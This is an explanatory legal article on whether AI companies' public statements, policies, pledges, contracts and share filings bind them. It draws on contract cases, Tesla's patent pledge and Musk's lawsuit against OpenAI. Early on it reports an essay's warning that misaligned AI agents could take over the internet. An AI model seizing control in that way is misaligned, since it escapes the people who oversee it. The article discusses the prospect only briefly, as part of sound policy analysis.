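# Can a CEO's public statements bind an AI company? The legal and reputational force of speeches, pledges and published policies

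## What kinds of public statement do AI companies make, and what would it mean for one to bind?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, regularly tell the public how they will develop, test and release those systems. Their leaders do this in interviews, social media posts, essays and testimony, and the companies do it in blog posts, published policies, pledges to governments and filings with financial regulators. The term "public statement" covers all of these and anything else a company or its leader says openly. Only a few public statements create duties that a court will enforce, but going back on the rest may still harm the company in other ways.

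AI companies in the United States wrote their own safety rules before legislators imposed any. In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. California and New York did not pass laws on the disclosure of such safety practices until 2025. Much of what outsiders expect of these companies is therefore still based on the companies' own statements.

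### What a sentence commits its speaker to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes long essays on his own website that contain many kinds of statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. That is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong without anyone having broken their word. His remark in the same essay that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 is an opinion. Neither statement is about what Anthropic will do.

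A public position is a stated view of what governments or the industry should do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. That was not a promise that Anthropic would hold back such a model on its own. Positions and promises are easy to confuse because a company often does a little of what it wants the law to require of everybody. In November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, and asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, sets out this gap. Anthropic can break its 14-day promise, but the longer wait binds nobody, including Anthropic, unless Congress acts.

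Statements of intention come closer to a promise. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intends to put substantial money behind its policy proposals. Such a statement is false if the speaker never had the intention, but not if the speaker had it and later changed course. Companies use similar hedges in less prominent places. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic introduces a list of nine risk-assessment techniques with the words "we may employ".

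A conditional promise binds only if its condition is met, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has been. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he opposes a halt to AI development partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders cannot observe what the company believes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objected that Amodei gave no reason to think he would notice if the belief were wrong, or would then stop. Conditions that depend on other people's conduct are easier to observe but may never be met. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets most of what Amodei calls "pacing" as a promise of this kind, which Anthropic will carry out only if the rest of the industry does the same.

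The exception is an outright promise. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company comparable to an employee's. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also promises to cover electricity price increases that its data centres may cause for consumers. Both are voluntary commitments, meaning statements of what a company itself will do that no law required it to make. Anthropic also states in the Hub that it is paying for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect those data centres. That is a claim of present fact, so it can be false on the day it is published, and the law generally treats a false statement of fact more harshly than a plan that was not carried out.

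### Words too vague to count

Even a statement worded as a promise may have too little content to enforce. American lawyers call such language puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and it usually gives no grounds for a lawsuit. The standard example is Papa John's slogan about better ingredients making better pizza. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, which recognised at least two varieties of puffery, an exaggerated boast that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on and a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion.

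Both varieties can apply to statements about companies as well as products. USLegal's *Puffery Law and Legal Definition* reproduces a 2009 ruling by a federal court in Arizona that applied the idea to loosely optimistic statements about a company and distinguished fact from puffery by "the specificity or generality of the claim". By that test, Amodei's statement that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" looks like puffery, but the figure of 100% of grid upgrades does not.

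Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, criticises the basis of the doctrine, arguing that courts assume without evidence that consumers do not rely on puffery. Her criticism has some relevance to AI companies, whose leaders present their safety language as serious and hope that legislators, recruits and customers will treat it that way. A company that defended a lawsuit by calling that language puffery would be arguing that no reasonable person should have believed it, which might win the case but do the company considerable harm.

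### Where the sentence appears

The form of a statement largely determines how many people review it beforehand and how hard it is to take back. Companies differ, but these are the usual arrangements.

| Form | Who normally approves it | How the company can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview or social media post | The speaker, sometimes with advice from communications staff | A later remark, a deletion, or silence |
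| Essay on a leader's own site | The leader, often after colleagues comment on drafts | An edit or a new essay |
| Company blog post or press release | Communications, policy and legal staff | A new post or an edit |
| Formal policy | Senior executives, often the board | The amendment procedure in the policy itself |
| Signed pledge | The chief executive or another senior officer, after legal review | An announcement, or simply ceasing to comply |
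| Contract | An officer with authority to sign | As its terms, the other party or the law allow |
| Regulatory filing (US share offering) | The top executives and a majority of directors, who sign it | A formal amendment or a withdrawal request to the regulator |

Speech is the least precise form because speakers drop qualifications. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic calls the RSP its voluntary safety policy and says it expects the policy to evolve. But in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that under the RSP "we have to" take stricter security and deployment measures as models reach certain levels of risk, which can sound to a listener like a legal duty.

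In a short post, it can be hard to tell whether an executive is endorsing an idea or committing the company to it. After the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-level access, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes both men as backing the call for pacing, though not the full plan, but only Altman named an action that his company could later fail to take.

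In an essay, it can be hard to tell whether a CEO is speaking personally or for the company. Amodei moves between "I believe" and what Anthropic will do, sometimes within a paragraph. He thanks many of Anthropic's staff for commenting on drafts of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so colleagues knew what he was going to say in the company's name, but that doesn't mean the board had agreed to it. Anthropic also published a company page under the same title. The page has a heading on "requirements for frontier developers", but these are requirements that Anthropic wants legislators to adopt, and publishing a position in the company's name does not make it a commitment.

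A formal policy is a document that the company adopts and publishes as its own rule, with a stated way of changing it. Critics tend to see the power to amend as a way to escape commitments. Amodei defends it from experience with the RSP. If a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while the list misses some of the largest risks. Since December 2025 Anthropic has kept two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 (the California transparency law) and other legal requirements, and the RSP, which remains voluntary. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document for the law and another "for real", which would mean that the company is freer to change the rules it takes more seriously.

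Regulatory filings are the most formal kind of public statement. A company files a Form S-1 with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a cover page that names the company's top officers and two outside law firms. It warns that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, but the company has to make changes by formal amendment. The filing also differs in tone from other public statements, with risks taking up 93 of its 335 pages, by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

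That autumn, Anthropic disclosed in the risk factors of its S-1 that it had put off pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) for a new model by more than a month. In his November essay, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. The Tech Trenches blogger treated these as the same delay and considered the filing better evidence that it had happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

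### Three senses of "bind"

People who disagree about whether a promise binds a company are often using the word differently.

A promise is legally binding if a court or regulator can enforce it, but such a promise can still require little of the company. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors have a great deal of room in deciding how to balance them.

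A statement binds internally when the company's own rules require the conduct it describes and someone inside is entitled to object if that conduct does not happen. Anthropic gives employees an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. It also sends regular risk reports to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors. Procedures like these can stop a product launch even when no judge would, but the people bound by the rules, or their superiors, can usually rewrite them.

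A promise binds in the reputational sense if breaking it would make customers, staff, investors or officials trust the company less. Amodei relies on reputation to influence his rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. A broken promise could presumably drive recruits to rivals instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

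However, reputational pressure only works on conduct that people can see. In its statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments of more than 16 AI companies to follow safety plans, and argued that governments need to enforce the transparency of those plans.

### Five questions to put to any statement

1. Who spoke, and with whose approval? A chief executive can sometimes commit a company without asking the board, through apparent authority, the power to bind that outsiders reasonably infer from how the company presents the speaker. A junior researcher's post will rarely have that effect.
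2. To whom? A named recipient has a reason to complain about a breach and sometimes a right to. The audience also helps decide which law applies, since consumers, investors and governments each have their own.
3. In what words? The type of sentence matters, and so do numbers, dates, definitions and conditions.
4. Who can check it? The Tech Trenches blogger pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the delayed training run or will see the new one. Amodei's general answer is the embedded evaluator, who can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, in a line quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.
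5. Who can enforce it, and with what remedy? A court may award money or order performance, a regulator may impose a fine, a board may dismiss an executive, and a customer may leave. For some promises there is nobody on the list.

### One promise in four forms

Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield AI, a fictional American developer, tells a podcast host, without clearing the line with anyone, "Outside testers will see our models before release." Almost every word of this apparent promise is open to interpretation. "Testers" could mean a specialist institute or a few friendly customers, "see" could mean a month of full access or an afternoon with a chatbot, and "release" might exclude a limited preview or use inside the company. A journalist could ask the likely testing organisations whether they had access. If they had not, Larkfield would be embarrassed, but the chief executive could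 say she had been describing a general aim. Nobody could do much more unless the remark misled customers or investors in a way the law recognises.

If the board adopts the promise as formal policy, lawyers and engineers have to decide what it means, and the text gets longer. It might require the company to give at least one independent organisation 21 days of access to any model above a stated capability level before public release, and require a named officer to confirm that this has happened. An employee who sees a launch scheduled for day 12 can then point to the rule, and the officer can delay the launch. Outsiders can tell whether the company has broken the rule or only disappointed them, at least if it publishes the dates. But the board can shorten the 21 days to 7 before the next model without breaking any rule, as long as it follows its own amendment procedure. Unless a statute gives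 the policy legal force, outsiders who dislike the change can only criticise it.

Next, Larkfield signs a pledge alongside several rivals and a government. Six company leaders did this with President Trump in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary document on AI safety controls. Officials can now question Larkfield about its promise, and competitors have an incentive to point out a lapse. Abandoning the pledge would also be more conspicuous than amending a policy. But the wording may well become vaguer, because every signatory has to accept it, and the 21 days could shrink to "appropriate external testing". If the text provides for no inspection and no penalty, Larkfield has taken on more political exposure and perhaps a weaker obligation.

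Finally, Larkfield signs a contract with a testing laboratory. Larkfield must provide access to each covered model 21 days before launch, and the laboratory must test the model and deliver a report. Both sides give something and both sign, so Larkfield can no longer change the terms alone. If it launches on day 12 of that period, the laboratory can sue for its losses, and if it gets to court early enough, it might obtain an order for access. But its losses may be little more than an unpaid fee, and it may prefer to keep a valuable client. The two parties can also agree to drop the clause, and a confidentiality term may prevent the laboratory from telling anyone. The podcast listeners who cared about the promise would normally have no claim under the contract, unless the parties meant it to benefit them, and they might never learn that Larkfield had broken it.

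## Can a CEO's words create a contract?

Under American and English law, a spoken promise or a social media post can sometimes create a contract without a signature. Anyone who wants to hold an AI company to such a contract must show that the chief executive had the power to make the promise for the company (authority), and that the words and the listener's response had the parts the law requires of a contract (formation). Chief executives usually have the authority, so a claim based on a speech or a post is more likely to fail on formation.

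### Who can promise for the company

A company acts only through people, and the law of agency decides whose acts count as the company's. A chief executive has actual authority when the company has given her the relevant power, either expressly, for instance in its bylaws or a board resolution, or by implication, because the job requires it. Apparent authority rests on how the company presents the speaker to outsiders. It can bind the company even to a promise that the board had privately forbidden.

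An executive's public promise can bind the executive but not the company, as the Washington State case *Barnes v. Treece* (1976) shows. In 1973 Warren Treece was vice-president of Vend-A-Win, a distributor of punchboards (a gambling game in which players punch hidden tickets out of a board). He told the state gambling commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked board, and the audience laughed. Vernon Barnes, a former bartender, saw the remark on the television news and remembered two rigged boards he had bought years earlier. He telephoned Treece, who told him that the offer was serious and that the money was held in escrow by a third party. The Washington Court of Appeals held that Treece had made a binding contract and owed the $100,000 himself, but that Vend-A-Win owed nothing.

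Under the court's test, apparent authority must come from the company's own conduct. The company must have knowingly let the agent act, or presented him as having the power, in a way that would lead a prudent person to believe he had it and ask no further questions. A vice-president does not have such power simply because of his title. Barnes had asked Treece whether the offer was serious but had never asked Vend-A-Win whether Treece could make it. Some facts favoured Barnes. Treece sat on the board and owned half the stock, and the company's secretary-treasurer had witnessed a receipt, written on company stationery, for one of the punchboards. But the appeal judges treated apparent authority as a question for the trial court, and held that the evidence supported its finding that Treece had none.

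A chief executive starts from a stronger position because the board has chosen this person to run the business and publicly says so. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), a federal appeals court in New York stated the usual American rule that a company's president can bind it in the usual course of business, but not to extraordinary contracts. For an AI company, usual business would normally include buying computing power, licensing a model to a customer and hiring a testing laboratory. A merger would be extraordinary, and Delaware law requires the board to approve it.

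Many safety promises fall between routine business decisions and those that need the board's approval. A chief executive who controls the training schedule can presumably promise to delay one training run by a month. A promise to stop developing frontier models indefinitely, or to give an outside body a veto over every release, would change the nature of the business, and a reasonable listener would want to know whether the board had agreed to it. UK law gives outsiders somewhat more protection. Under the Companies Act 2006, limits that a company's constitution places on its directors' powers generally do not affect someone who dealt with the company in good faith.

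A company can also adopt an unauthorised promise later, which lawyers call ratification. Barnes argued that Vend-A-Win had done this by keeping silent. The court accepted that a company may ratify a promise by keeping its benefits, or by failing to disown it within a reasonable time once it knows the facts. But Barnes had sued only two weeks after Treece's remark, and there was no evidence that Vend-A-Win had gained anything from it. The appeal judges said they might have weighed this evidence differently, but they let stand the trial court's finding that the company had not ratified the promise. An AI company that left its chief executive's promise on its website for a year and quoted it to customers would find it much harder to argue that she spoke only for herself.

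### Four public promises in court

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance, reasonably definite terms and consideration, which means something given in exchange. Consideration can be money or trouble that someone takes at the speaker's request. Courts judge whether these requirements are met by what a reasonable listener would have understood, not by what the speaker privately intended. Most commercial contracts exchange one promise for another. In a unilateral contract, only one side makes a promise, and the other accepts by doing what the promisor requested, such as returning a lost dog. When a public promise becomes a contract, it is usually a unilateral one.

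In four of the best-known cases on public promises, claimants won two and lost two. *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided in December 1892 but which is usually cited as an 1893 case, concerned a newspaper advertisement for a device held to the nose to ward off influenza. *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (1999), in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned a television commercial. In *Augstein v. Leslie* (2012), the same court ruled on a musician's public plea for the return of his stolen laptop. In *Kolodziej v. Mason* (2014), available on FindLaw, a federal appeals court applied Florida law to a remark that a defence lawyer made in a television interview.

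| Case | Words used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Carlill* | "100l. reward will be paid" to any person who caught influenza after using the ball as directed for two weeks | Contract; the company owed £100 |
| *Leonard* | "HARRIER FIGHTER 7,000,000 PEPSI POINTS" | No contract |
| *Augstein* | "I raised the reward for my intellectual property to $1mm" | Valid offer |
| *Kolodziej* | "I'll pay them a million dollars if they can do it" | No contract |

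The courts treated the musician's million dollars as a real offer and the lawyer's as a figure of speech, so the size of the sum does not explain the results. They paid more attention to what the speakers had done besides talking. The smoke ball company's advertisement said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges relied on this in refusing to treat the reward as a mere puff. Lord Justice Bowen thought that people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays them, and that the extravagance "is no reason in law" to release them from their promises.

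James Cheney Mason, the lawyer in *Kolodziej*, had done nothing comparable. While defending a man accused of four murders, he argued that his client could not have got from an aeroplane at Atlanta's airport to his hotel in 28 minutes. NBC broadcast an edited version of his challenge. Dustin Kolodziej, a law student, filmed himself making the journey in time and demanded the million dollars. The judges noted that Mason had set no money aside, was not advertising anything, gave no contact details and never confirmed that he was serious. They compared his words to "I'll eat my hat" and asked why Kolodziej had not telephoned Mason first. Barnes had telephoned Treece, and Treece's answers turned a line that had made people laugh into an offer. A chief executive's offhand remark could become more binding in the same way if the company's press office later confirmed that she had meant it.

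In *Leonard*, the commercial showed a teenager landing a military jet at his school. John Leonard tried to claim the jet, which cost roughly $23 million, by sending PepsiCo fifteen points and a cheque for about $700,000 to buy the remaining points. The judge found that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial as a serious offer. She also held that it would not have been an offer even if it had been serious, because advertisements are normally invitations to negotiate and this one referred viewers to a catalogue that did not list the jet. An advertisement counts as an offer only if it is clear and definite and leaves nothing to negotiate. For example, a Minnesota shop made an offer when it advertised three fur coats at a dollar each, first come, first served.

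After the dispute began, PepsiCo raised the price in the commercial to 700 million points and then added the words "Just Kidding". The judge refused to treat either change as an admission that the first version had been serious, so a company can probably clarify a statement without strengthening the case of people who misread it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000), including its further ground that the alleged sale did not satisfy New York's rule requiring some contracts to be in writing. Many American states have a similar rule for agreements that nobody could carry out within a year, and it might defeat a long-term promise made in an interview.

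In *Augstein*, the musician Ryan Leslie argued that nobody should treat a YouTube video as an offer, because people use YouTube for advertising. The judge replied that the medium does not decide whether a statement is an offer. Leslie had raised the reward from $20,000 to a million dollars, repeated it on MTV and explained that the laptop and hard drive held valuable unreleased music. He also wanted one specific act, the return of his property, and was not inviting negotiation. Armin Augstein had handed the property to the German police, but Leslie said that he could not find the music on the drive. The manufacturer had erased the drive after Augstein demanded his reward, so the judge ordered the jury to assume that the music had been there. HipHop-N-More's *Ryan Leslie Ordered to Pay $1 Million for Recovered Laptop* (2012) reported that the jury found against Leslie.

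Courts tolerate some vagueness. The smoke ball advertisement did not say how long the protection lasted, and the judges suggested three possible limits. They did not have to choose, because Mrs Carlill fell ill while still using the ball and would have won under any of them. In *Kolodziej*, however, the gaps affected whether the student had met the challenge. He started timing from a front-row seat in first class, although the accused man would have sat in coach, and he finished at a different hotel, which he believed stood on the site of the original.

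The smoke ball company also argued that it could not have a contract with the whole world, and that Mrs Carlill had never told it that she accepted. The judges answered that the company had made an offer to everyone but a contract only with those who did what it asked, and that doing so was enough to accept an offer of this kind. They found consideration both in the trouble she took to use the ball three times a day for two weeks and in the extra sales the company could expect if people used its product. Finally, the company suggested that it had made a promise "in honour". Lord Justice Smith said he did not know what that could mean, unless it meant a promise for which nothing had been given in return, as is the case with most voluntary commitments by AI companies.

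### Promises without an exchange

Promissory estoppel allows an American court to enforce some promises that lack consideration. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rule in section 90 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which many state courts follow. The claimant has to show four things:

1. The defendant made a promise. A prediction or an opinion is not enough, and many courts require the promise to be clear and definite.
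2. The defendant should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act, or hold back from acting.
3. Someone did so because of the promise. A claimant who never heard it, or would have done the same anyway, fails here.
4. Only enforcement can avoid an injustice. Courts consider how much the claimant lost and how sensible it was to trust the promise.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer introduced earlier, announces that it will keep an old model available to customers until the end of 2028. A small software firm spends $200,000 building a product on that model, and Larkfield switches it off in 2027. The announcement was definite, Larkfield must have expected customers to build on it, and the firm has invoices to show what it did as a result. Even so, a court may limit the remedy as justice requires, so the firm might recover its $200,000 but not the profits it had hoped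 for. Larkfield would probably reply that its terms of service let it withdraw any model at any time, which would make the firm's trust in the announcement look less reasonable.

English law is stricter. Lawyers there call promissory estoppel "a shield and not a sword" because it can generally stop someone from enforcing a right they promised not to enforce, but it does not give the other side a new right to sue.

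### Tesla's promise not to sue

The difference between a defence and a claim also matters in the United States, as a promise by Tesla's chief executive illustrates. In *All Our Patent Are Belong To You*, Elon Musk (2014) wrote that Tesla would "not initiate patent lawsuits against anyone who, in good faith, wants to use" its technology. Someone relying on that sentence would have little trouble showing that Musk had authority to speak for Tesla, because he signed the post as chief executive, named Tesla as the party making the promise, and published it on the company's blog.

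Contract formation is harder to show. James Love, a patent attorney interviewed in Fortune's *The one asterisk on Tesla's patent giveaway* (2014), understood the post to mean that Tesla would not use its patents offensively, but the magazine noted that the words "good faith" left the company leeway. Musk did little to narrow them, saying that Tesla was "looking for common sense and fairness", according to JD Supra's *Take Off Every Zig*. Tesla also kept the patents, as CPIP's *Tesla's New Patent Policy* (2014) stressed in response to press reports that it was abandoning them. It could therefore still sue anyone it accused of bad faith, or perhaps sell the patents to a buyer who had promised nothing.

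Consideration is also doubtful, because Musk had not asked anyone for a particular act in return. JD Supra observed that the pledge could help Tesla by speeding up the adoption of electric cars and the building of charging stations, and a carmaker might compare this benefit to the smoke ball company's extra sales. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law journal note on the pledge, concludes that it is probably not an enforceable contract but argues that courts can and should enforce it. The note would resolve the vagueness by counting all behaviour as good faith except suing Tesla for infringement.

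Tesla later published a fuller version on the legal pages of its website. There it describes the pledge as irrevocable and legally binding on Tesla and its successors. It also defines bad faith, including asserting intellectual property rights against Tesla, challenging its patents and selling imitations of its products. A carmaker relying on that document would have a much better case than one relying only on the blog post.

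Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, has argued that courts should enforce patent pledges even when individual companies cannot prove that they relied on them. Companies make these pledges to a whole market to encourage others to invest in a shared technology. A parts supplier may build a factory because the industry has adopted a design, even if nobody there has read the pledge that made the design safe to use. Contreras therefore proposed in 2015 that courts should apply promissory estoppel but presume that the market relied on the pledge, unless the company that made it proves otherwise. He borrowed the idea from American securities law, where courts sometimes presume that investors relied on a market price.

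The theory fits patents well because a pledge can change what a whole industry builds. But it is still a proposal for reform, and it would benefit some companies that would have made the same investment anyway. It would also be hard to extend to a promise about a company's own safety practices, which may reassure many people without causing them to spend anything.

A carmaker that Tesla sued for infringing its patents could plead equitable estoppel, a related defence under American patent law, without needing the theory or a contract. It would have to show that Tesla's conduct had led it to believe that Tesla would not enforce the patents, that it had relied on that belief, and that it would suffer material harm if the suit went ahead. If it had read Musk's post before investing in a production line, it would have evidence on all three points. It would not have to show that it had given Tesla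 anything in return. Nor would it have to put a figure on its damages, since it would only be asking the court to reject Tesla's claim.

Suppose instead that Tesla withdrew the pledge and a carmaker, fearing a lawsuit, redesigned its vehicles at great expense. To recover that cost from Tesla, the carmaker would have to establish a contract or promissory estoppel, prove that the withdrawal caused the redesign, and answer the objection that Musk never promised to keep the offer open for ever. Its claim would be weak, even though the same pledge would give it a fairly strong defence if Tesla sued.

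This distinction limits how outsiders can use AI companies' safety promises in court. A developer's promise not to sue researchers who probe its models for flaws would work like Tesla's, because the developer could break it only by going to court, where the researcher could raise it as a defence. But a developer can break a promise about training without suing anyone, so an outsider would have no proceedings in which to raise the promise as a defence.

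### A promise to pause training

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive says in a recorded interview, "If our safeguards fail, we will pause training." She probably has authority to promise a short pause, for the reasons given above. But her statement is too indefinite for a court to enforce easily. She does not specify which safeguards count, how badly they must fail, who decides that they have failed, or how long the pause lasts. "Training" could mean training one model or all of them. A judge can fill in a missing time limit, as in *Carlill*, but here the judge would have to write most of the agreement.

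A reasonable listener might well believe that the chief executive was serious, but would probably take her to be describing company policy and would have no reason to think there was an offer to accept. Mrs Carlill and Augstein became parties to a contract by doing what the speaker had asked for. The chief executive has asked nobody to do anything, so no act by a member of the public can make that person the promisee, the one to whom she owes the promise. For the same reason, there is no acceptance or consideration.

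Promissory estoppel would remove the need for consideration, but the claimant would still have to show reliance and loss. A customer might say that it chose Larkfield over a cheaper rival because of the interview, and an engineer might say that she took a lower salary to work there for the same reason. Either would need evidence, such as an email from the time, that the promise had made the difference. The customer would also have to show a loss even though it received the service it paid for, and its best answer might be the difference in price. The engineer would face the objection that she received the salary she had agreed to. Someone who feared the consequences of unsafe AI would have no financial loss to show. If the model that Larkfield should have paused injured somebody, the victim would more naturally sue for negligence, where the broken promise might be useful evidence but would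 not be the basis of the claim.

Standing is a further obstacle in US federal courts. A claimant must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and worry shared with the general public does not normally qualify. Even if a claimant has standing, the court might not order a pause in training. Courts usually award money for a broken promise and order performance only when money would be inadequate, and many judges would hesitate to supervise the training of an AI model.

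A customer contract that repeated the promise could solve most of these problems. For example, a hospital group might pay Larkfield $5 million a year for access to its models, under a contract that requires Larkfield to suspend all training of new models within 48 hours if any user gets past a safeguard listed in an appendix. Training could resume only when a named laboratory reports that the fault is fixed. The hospital group is the promisee, and its payments are the consideration. The appendix and the laboratory's report define "fail" and "pause". Because loss would be hard to prove, the contract could fix a sum for each week of unauthorised training, which American courts will generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty. The contract could also let the hospitals cancel without a fee, which they may find more useful than a lawsuit.

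The contract can also weaken the promise. Commercial agreements often include a clause stating that the written document is the parties' whole agreement. If Larkfield's standard terms contain such a clause and do not mention a pause, a customer will struggle to rely on the interview, even if a salesperson sent the customer a link to it. A buyer that cares about the promise therefore needs to get it written into the contract before signing.

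Other relationships can also supply the missing parts. An engineer could negotiate an employment contract that entitles her to a year's pay if she resigns because Larkfield failed to pause. A donor might argue that he gave money in return for a promise about how an organisation would develop AI, as Musk did in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Larkfield could make its promise enforceable by strangers if it copied the smoke ball company. It could deposit $1 million with a bank and offer the money to the first person to prove that Larkfield had trained a model within 30 days of a listed safeguard failure. The offer would be definite and plainly serious, and it would ask for a specific act in return. The winner could sue for the money but would have no right to make Larkfield stop training.

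## Did OpenAI's founding promises bind it?

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founding promises bound it. Elon Musk, who helped found the organisation in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed those promises. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained written commitments from OpenAI on some of the same subjects without going to trial.

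### What OpenAI promised, and where

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, it promised "to benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit in the federal trial court for northern California, quoted those words in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The announcement would be very hard to treat as a contract because OpenAI asked nobody to do anything in return.

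OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it, has more force. Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025): OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would try to publish its technology for others to use freely. Directors of a nonprofit must use its assets for the purposes in its certificate, so those purposes bound OpenAI from the start. But "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the directors a lot of discretion over open source, and a donor may not be able to sue to enforce either provision.

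The founders' emails were more personal. In June 2015 Sam Altman described to Musk a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed and discussed creating a for-profit company. That September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", saying that otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, but neither he nor Altman wrote that it would always be one.

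In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In the most specific one, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter came too late to explain most of Musk's donations. He had stopped giving $5 million a quarter in 2017, though he went on paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

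### From a contract to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, for breach of contract over OpenAI's founding aims (Fortune, 2025). He alleged a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit and share the technology openly, but had no signed document with that title and relied on the emails and the certificate. He dropped the case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put in tens of millions without a written contract. His lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". She called it "a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

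A month later she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial. She found that, apart from the emails, there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions. She called Musk's chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up".

In May 2025 she dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract, meaning one stated in words. Both sides accepted that no single document contained the contract, and she rejected Musk's argument that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract. She found that he had alleged enough to proceed with a claim for breach of an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behave.

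The launch announcement did not help Musk either. He had sued for false advertising, but Gonzalez Rogers held that the announcement could not have misled him because he had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months earlier, and had helped to write the announcement. On his fraud claim, however, she held that the alleged private promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit were specific enough not to count as puffery.

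The implied contract claim never reached a jury. Gonzalez Rogers required Musk to choose between it and unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone unfairly kept at the claimant's expense. In October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment, which went to trial alongside the charitable trust claim.

A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property intending the recipient to use it for a charitable purpose. Unlike a contract, it does not require an exchange. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for cancer research, the hospital may not spend the money on a car park, even though the donor received nothing in return. The remedy also differs, because a court enforcing a trust tries to return the property to its purpose rather than compensate the claimant. Musk asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and for Altman and Brockman to be removed, according to Michigan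 Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's donations were gifts of this kind, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Musk said his donations came with two terms, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers held that this was a genuine dispute for trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's terms must add something to what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even if the hospital would do medical research anyway.

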